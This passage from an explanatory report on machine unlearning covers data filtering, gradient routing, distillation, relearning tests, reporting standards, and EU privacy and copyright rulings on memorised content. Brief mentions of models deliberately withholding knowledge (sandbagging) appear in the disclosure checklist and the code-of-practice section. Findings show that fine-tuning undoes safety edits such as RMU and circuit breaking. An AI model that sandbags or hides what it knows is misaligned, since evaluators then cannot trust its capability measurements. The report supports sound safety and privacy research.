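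Someone still has to think of the questions. Asking where Jane Doe works is easier than listing every fact about her, and a standard set of questions could cover employers, addresses and relatives, but it would miss anything unusual. After training, the models sometimes refused to answer and sometimes gave invented answers or gibberish. Scholten and colleagues aimed only to remove information from a model's outputs and left relearning tests to future work, so the facts may remain in the weights.

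### Leaving the material out of the training data

If the training data never included the material, the model has nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that the word list alone would have removed from the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

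The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on WMDP biosecurity questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the standard multiple-choice version because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores between 25% and 46% in other studies may therefore reflect test-taking tricks as well as knowledge.

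The strongest evidence comes from training the filtered models further. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted learning the material. Earlier safeguards applied after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations for harmful text. If a filtered model does learn the facts from further training, it is learning them for the first time. These models can therefore serve as reference models in relearning tests of hazardous biology, where researchers have usually had none.

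Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. A model can learn about an unwanted subject from a few words in a document about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

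An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model using about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and as well as the largest document-filtered model using about 1/30. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but did not noticeably affect other subjects.

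They also measured how much training on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one edited with RMU, while a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. That advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so the benefit probably depends on how thoroughly the filter removes the subject and how much new text someone has for relearning it.

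Filtering still requires a description of the target. O'Brien and colleagues had another model extract their list of terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. A list of technical words is easier to write than a list of every dangerous fact, but a fact described in ordinary language could get past the filter.

It also requires the developer to know the target before training. A person who asks for removal afterwards would have to wait for the next model. Developers can partly anticipate such requests by removing personal details about everyone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data and removing duplicate passages to reduce memorisation.

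### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a research paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the summaries.

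For a model available only through a company's website, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let only trusted users access a database of sensitive research. The model could then help legitimate researchers without holding the information in its weights.

Privacy requests raise a similar problem when a model can search documents. *K-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and finds that they can leak personal details from documents they retrieve or from text already in their prompt. Removing those details from the weights does not stop this, so a company that removes someone's address from its model also has to remove it from any database the model can search.

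### When the target is a skill

Filtering may work less well on a skill that draws on other abilities. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The company kept the material that teaches general coding.

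The cuts had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without them solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved far more than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

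This is an imperfect test of filtering because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts came after K3 had learned whatever it knew about hacking. The large improvement over K3 is probably also due to better general coding, since finding and exploiting a flaw requires understanding how a program works. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks, but removing everything that helps a model work out an attack would also make the model worse at programming.

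### Suppressing or confining knowledge during training

Filters make mistakes, and harmless documents can also teach a model about the target. *DETER* (2026) therefore adds repeated unlearning to filtered training. From a chosen point onwards, training pauses at regular intervals for a few unlearning steps on some of the documents the filter removed, then continues on the filtered data. The forget set comes from the filter, so the developer doesn't need the model's answers to build it. The model does train on the unwanted documents, but only to unlearn them.

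Gradient routing takes another approach by confining the target knowledge to one part of the model. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted subject before training starts. When a text belongs to that subject, training changes only the reserved weights:

Δθ = −η · m ⊙ g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is a list with a 1 for each weight that the text may change and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

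Rathi and Radford note that gradient routing should in principle cope better than filtering with mislabelled texts. If the reserved part already handles a subject, it may also learn most of what an unlabelled text on that subject teaches. The approach suits a broad subject such as virology better than a privacy request, because the developer has to choose what to confine before training. Reserving a part for all personal information would avoid having to predict who will request removal, but deleting that part would also remove facts about public figures.

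### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. To remove knowledge this way, a developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher and then trains a student that starts from random weights. Because the student never receives the teacher's weights, it should mostly not learn knowledge that the teacher still has but does not express.

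Starting from random weights matters. Imitation alone left detectable traces of the secret texts in Rupa and Andy's small model, but the new network in Kodama and colleagues' experiment encoded the clauses differently from the old one.

Rathi and Radford cite work from 2025 in which a student trained this way matched a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiment used models with at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of further training to recover the knowledge. Their own test of filtered models ran 20 times as long on models about 14 times as large, so it is much stronger evidence of resistance to such training.

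Distillation also needs a lot of text and enough computing power to train a new model, so running it for each privacy request is impractical. A developer could instead collect requests and handle them together whenever it trains a new student for other reasons.

The student can inherit faults from the teacher. If NPO has made a correct answer unusually improbable, a student that copies the teacher's probabilities may learn to avoid that answer too, which would preserve a clue to it. The student can also learn any fact that the original unlearning missed if the distillation text leads the teacher to express it. Leaving out text about the target would reduce this risk, but the developer would need to know which text to leave out.

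## What a claim of removal should state and show

A developer who says that a model has forgotten someone's address could mean that the model stopped giving the address in a short test, or that its training data never included it. These claims need very different evidence. Other people can check a claim of removal only if the developer specifies what they tested and what finding would prove the claim wrong.

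### Four claims

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence | Access needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not produce the knowledge under stated prompts | Every prompt, sampling setting and answer, with the original model's answers for comparison | Permission to query both models | A correct answer to one of those prompts that guessing doesn't explain |
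| A stated elicitation effort failed to extract the knowledge | A record of the methods and time spent, and proof that they work on a model known to hold the knowledge | Queries for prompting, weights for probes | A successful extraction with the same methods and budget |
| Stated further training recovered no more than in a reference model | Scores for the edited, original and reference models after the same training | The weights of all three models, or a service for fine-tuning them | A reliably higher score for the edited model than for the reference |
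| The knowledge was never in the training data | A complete record of the data, and a search for the fact in any wording | The data from every stage of training | One passage that states or implies the fact |

A claim about stated prompts covers only a test that has already happened. To cover future answers, the developer has to restate it as a limit on the leak rate. For example, 300 trials without a leak support a limit of 1%. Deeb and Roger match each kind of unlearning test to the threat it addresses. They match direct prompting to regular use, where someone brings out the information by accident. Direct prompting therefore gives little evidence about what people could get if they were trying.

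When an elicitation effort fails, either the knowledge is gone or the methods were poor. One check is to train a copy of the original model to refuse questions about the target, then try the same methods on the copy. The copy probably still holds the knowledge, which further training can confirm. If the methods can't extract it from the copy, their failure on the edited model is little evidence of removal. The size of the effort matters too. If another team later extracts the knowledge with ten times the budget, nobody should keep relying on the original claim, even though it remains true for the effort it stated.

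The comparison with a reference model is easy to get wrong statistically. Suppose that after the same training, the edited model answers 14 of 100 test questions correctly and the reference model answers 10. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equal, because the true gap could be as large as 13 percentage points. The developer should choose an acceptable margin before the test, and claim success only if the top of the 95% range for the difference is below it. If both models answer a share p of the questions and the margin is d, the test needs at least

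n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96/d)²

questions. With p at 10% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 280 questions, far more than one private person is likely to supply. The developer should also report the results of ordinary prompts, because an edit that hides each fact separately could pass the relearning test.

A claim that a model never trained on a fact can be true only of a new model, because editing a model doesn't change what it was trained on. The record of its training data has to include fine-tuning data and any text that other models wrote. If training started from an older model's weights, the record has to cover that model's training data too. If the model states the fact without access to documents, and the fact is hard to guess, the search of the training data probably missed something. But if the data contained nothing that depended on the fact, the weights cannot contain information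 about it, so a true claim of this kind meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal.

### What a report should disclose

- How the developer found the items in the forget set, including the prompts, the filters and any search of the training data.
- The estimated coverage of the forget set, and which facts the estimate is based on.
- Who wrote the test questions, and whether they did so before anyone prompted the model.
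- Which reference model the developer used, and how it differs from the edited model.
- The sampling budget: the number of wordings, the number of answers to each, and the temperature and top-p settings.
- The training budget: the text and every setting tried, not only the best one.
- The uncertainty in each result, including grading mistakes and whether the calculation treats related facts as independent.
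- Known gaps, such as untested languages, damage to other knowledge, and whether anyone looked for deliberate withholding.

A public report on a privacy request can't reproduce the forget set or the test questions, because they contain the details the person wanted removed. An outside auditor could hold them instead. The developer also has to decide what to do with the forget set after the edit. Building it turns scattered traces in the weights into a readable file about the person, and keeping that file on an ordinary server may make the details easier to find than before.

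### A report on an invented case

In this invented example, 60 private individuals ask a company to remove their personal details from a model with 8 billion parameters, which customers can use only through the company's website. Before the company prompts the model about them, each person writes ten questions about themselves and gives the answers to an auditor. The auditor trains the model further on the facts about 30 of the people and then tests it on the other 30.

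| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forget set | 900 items from five free-recall lists per person, follow-up questions and a consistency filter |
| Test questions | 300 questions, ten from each of 30 people |
| Coverage | After further training, the original model answered 160 of the 300 questions. The forget set contained 96 of those 160 facts, or 60% (95% range 52–68%) |
| Reference model | An earlier model of the same size. A search of its training data found none of the 30 names |
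| Sampling budget | Five wordings per question and 20 answers per wording, at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit |
| Training budget | Up to three passes over 300 facts about the other 30 people, at six learning rates, with the best result reported for each model |
| Uncertainty | The ranges treat all facts as independent, so the true ranges are probably wider |
| Known gaps | English only. No search for deliberate withholding. The reference model is older and may be worse at guessing |

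The results cover the 160 facts that the original model could answer after training.

| Test | Facts tested | Correct, edited model | Correct, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 100 | 96 in the forget set | 9 | 8 |
| At least one correct answer in 100 | 64 missing from it | 50 | 6 |
| Correct after further training | 96 in the forget set | 27 | 7 |
| Correct after further training | 64 missing from it | 58 | 5 |

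When prompted about the facts in the forget set, the edited model showed no clear difference from the reference. The gap was one percentage point, with a range from 7 points below the reference to 9 above it. After further training, the gap was 21 points, with a range of 10 to 31. After subtracting the reference model's score, the recovery rate is (27 − 7)/(96 − 7), or 22%. The edit had much less effect on the facts missing from the forget set, and the model still gave most of them in response to ordinary questions.

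The strongest claim these numbers support is: "We targeted 96 known facts. Prompting recovered nine of them from the edited model and eight from a model that never learned them. Further training recovered 27 from the edited model and seven from the other. The edited model also still gave 50 of the 64 known facts that we missed." The company can't say that it removed these people's details, or even that the model has stopped giving them.

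It could add the 64 missed facts to the forget set and edit the model again. It would then need new test questions, because the second edit would have targeted every known fact that the old questions covered.

### Whether suppression is enough

Suppose a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and people can use the model only by sending it questions. Jane Doe is harmed when someone reads her address. If nobody outside the company can extract the address from the weights, it's hard to see how its presence there hurts her. Besides editing the model, the company can filter its outputs, limit repeated questions and correct a leak for every user at once. It can also estimate the remaining harm. If people ask about Jane Doe 200 times a year and 1% of the answers reveal her address, there are about two disclosures a year. A filter that catches 90% of them would cut this to about one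 every five years.

A stricter rule might also be impossible to meet. Every edit Deeb and Roger tested on facts from a model's original training left at least 88% of the original accuracy recoverable. If regulators required removal from the weights, companies might have to retrain their models, withdraw them or make claims they could not support. Ren and colleagues suggest the standard should depend on the purpose of the removal. In their view, data protection law may demand strong guarantees, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only that the model's outputs no longer contain it.

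Those who want removal from the weights can reply that access to a model changes. A company that hosts a model today may later publish its weights, lose them to a thief or let customers fine-tune the model. A filter on the company's website doesn't protect a copy on someone else's computer, and the company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Five examples from the retain set were enough to undo most of one RMU edit, so a customer who fine-tuned a model for an unrelated purpose might restore the knowledge without noticing.

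Elicitation methods also improve, while published weights stay the same. Deeb and Roger express the aim of unlearning as

U* = argmin over U of [max over attacks of E(accuracy on V after the attack)]

Here U is an unlearning method, V is the set of held-out facts, and E is the average over different ways of splitting the facts into training and test groups. The best method, U*, minimizes how much the most successful attack can recover. Testers can try only some attacks, so they can underestimate how much is recoverable, and someone may find a better attack after the company publishes the weights.

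This is also a reason to doubt that suppressing harmful knowledge is enough. Few people will question a model thousands of times about a private individual, but someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous has a reason to keep trying, and could fine-tune the model if its weights were available.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the weights will stay restricted for as long as they exist. If a company hosts the model, offers no fine-tuning and commits to new tests before releasing the weights or offering fine-tuning, a well-documented elicitation effort is a reasonable standard for a privacy request. A company that publishes weights or sells fine-tuning should have to pass a relearning test, because its users will be able to train the model too. For dangerous biology in published weights, the best-supported method so far is to leave the material out of the training data, because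 O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training.

### What data protection law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data if, for example, the organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. According to Ren and colleagues, an organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. The regulation dates from 2016 and contains no rule on what erasing data from a model's weights would involve.

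The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, gives more detailed guidance. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) answered questions from the Irish authority, including whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This question concerns the whole model rather than one person's request, but answering it requires judging what remains in the weights.

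The EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training. Authorities should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given cost, time and technological developments, including direct access to the model. They should also consider the possibility of unintended disclosure.

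This guidance partly supports each side of the dispute over suppression. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need different testing from one available to the public. But it notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries without affecting direct extraction. A developer who had only suppressed someone's details would therefore struggle to show that a model with published weights was anonymous.

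The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The attacks it lists include reconstruction of training data and recitation of training text, but not relearning. It advises authorities to check who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, along with the results and any remaining risks. If an authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

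The EDPB also notes in its opinion that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model may have inferred it statistically. This supports Kim and colleagues' decision to keep false statements in the forget set if a model repeats them consistently.

Companies have a strong legal incentive to report success. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully but later made it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, provided that the operation involved no personal data. But the EDPB does not prescribe a test for anonymity or give a number for how low the likelihood of extracting personal data must be to count as "insignificant". It says that its list of possible evidence is not exhaustive and that no item on it is conclusive.

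Ren and colleagues note that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data. Such a summary might list the main websites a developer used, but it would not show whether any page mentioned Jane Doe.

The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a rule on elicitation. Developers who sign it agree to test models that pose systemic risks with methods strong enough to limit missed capabilities and sandbagging, and at least as strong as those available to likely misusers. A few plain questions about pathogens would not meet that standard. But the code is about measuring what a model can do, so it doesn't define when knowledge has left the weights, and it wasn't written for individual privacy requests.

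### What courts have said about memorised works

Copyright cases raise the more direct question of whether a memorised work in a model's weights is legally a copy. On 11 November 2025, a Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the model's answer to a simple prompt.

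Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the judges treated the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as separate reproductions. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data, but not the training itself. The central finding, as translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), was that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". The judges did not think they needed to establish in detail how memorisation works.

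On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, which offers an AI music generator (LG München I, 2026). It prohibited Suno from storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth as model parameters in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno had argued that the parameters contained only mathematical patterns. The judges compared them to MP3 and JPEG files, which also store a work in altered form, and held that parameters can contain a copy even if perceiving it requires full access to them. By that reasoning, an edit that only stopped the model from generating a song would probably leave an illegal copy in place.

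The evidence in the Suno case nevertheless came from outputs. Staff of GEMA and its lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style 338 times, including 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA said it then chose, for each song, the output that showed the infringement most clearly. Suno objected that the lyrics had heavily constrained the rhythm and melody, but the judges found that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the results.

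One convincing match may be enough to show that a model holds a song, so choosing the clearest match is reasonable for that purpose. It doesn't show how often the song appears, and failing to find a match would not show that the song was gone. A rights holder without access to the weights might not be able to tell whether a company had removed a song or only suppressed it.

Both rulings may change. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and the law firm MME (2026) says the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says the appeal was still pending on the day of the Suno ruling, which was not final either. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the OpenAI ruling stretches the legal meaning of reproduction far beyond what was intended by applying it to incidental memorisation.

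Courts outside Germany have ruled differently. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty against Stability AI, a UK court ruled that AI models do not count as infringing copies. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts that ruling with the OpenAI decision, and The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Suno decision also contradicts it. Taylor Wessing notes that the US court in *Kadrey v. Meta* considered memorisation only as a risk that the model would reproduce text and harm the market for the original, and did not analyse whether the weights were copies. The court found little proof of such reproduction. Under that approach, suppressing the text in outputs would remove most of the problem.

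Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports the most recent European development. On 3 November 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, found in an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland* that a chatbot that reuses press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights. The court has not yet ruled. Editing a model's weights would not resolve a complaint like this, because the chatbot can retrieve an article it never memorised.

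None of these laws and rulings sets a standard for verifying removal. The order against Suno bans storing the songs in the model's parameters but does not specify a test for showing that they are gone. The GDPR and the EDPB's opinion don't specify one for personal data either, so authorities and courts have to decide case by case what evidence is enough.
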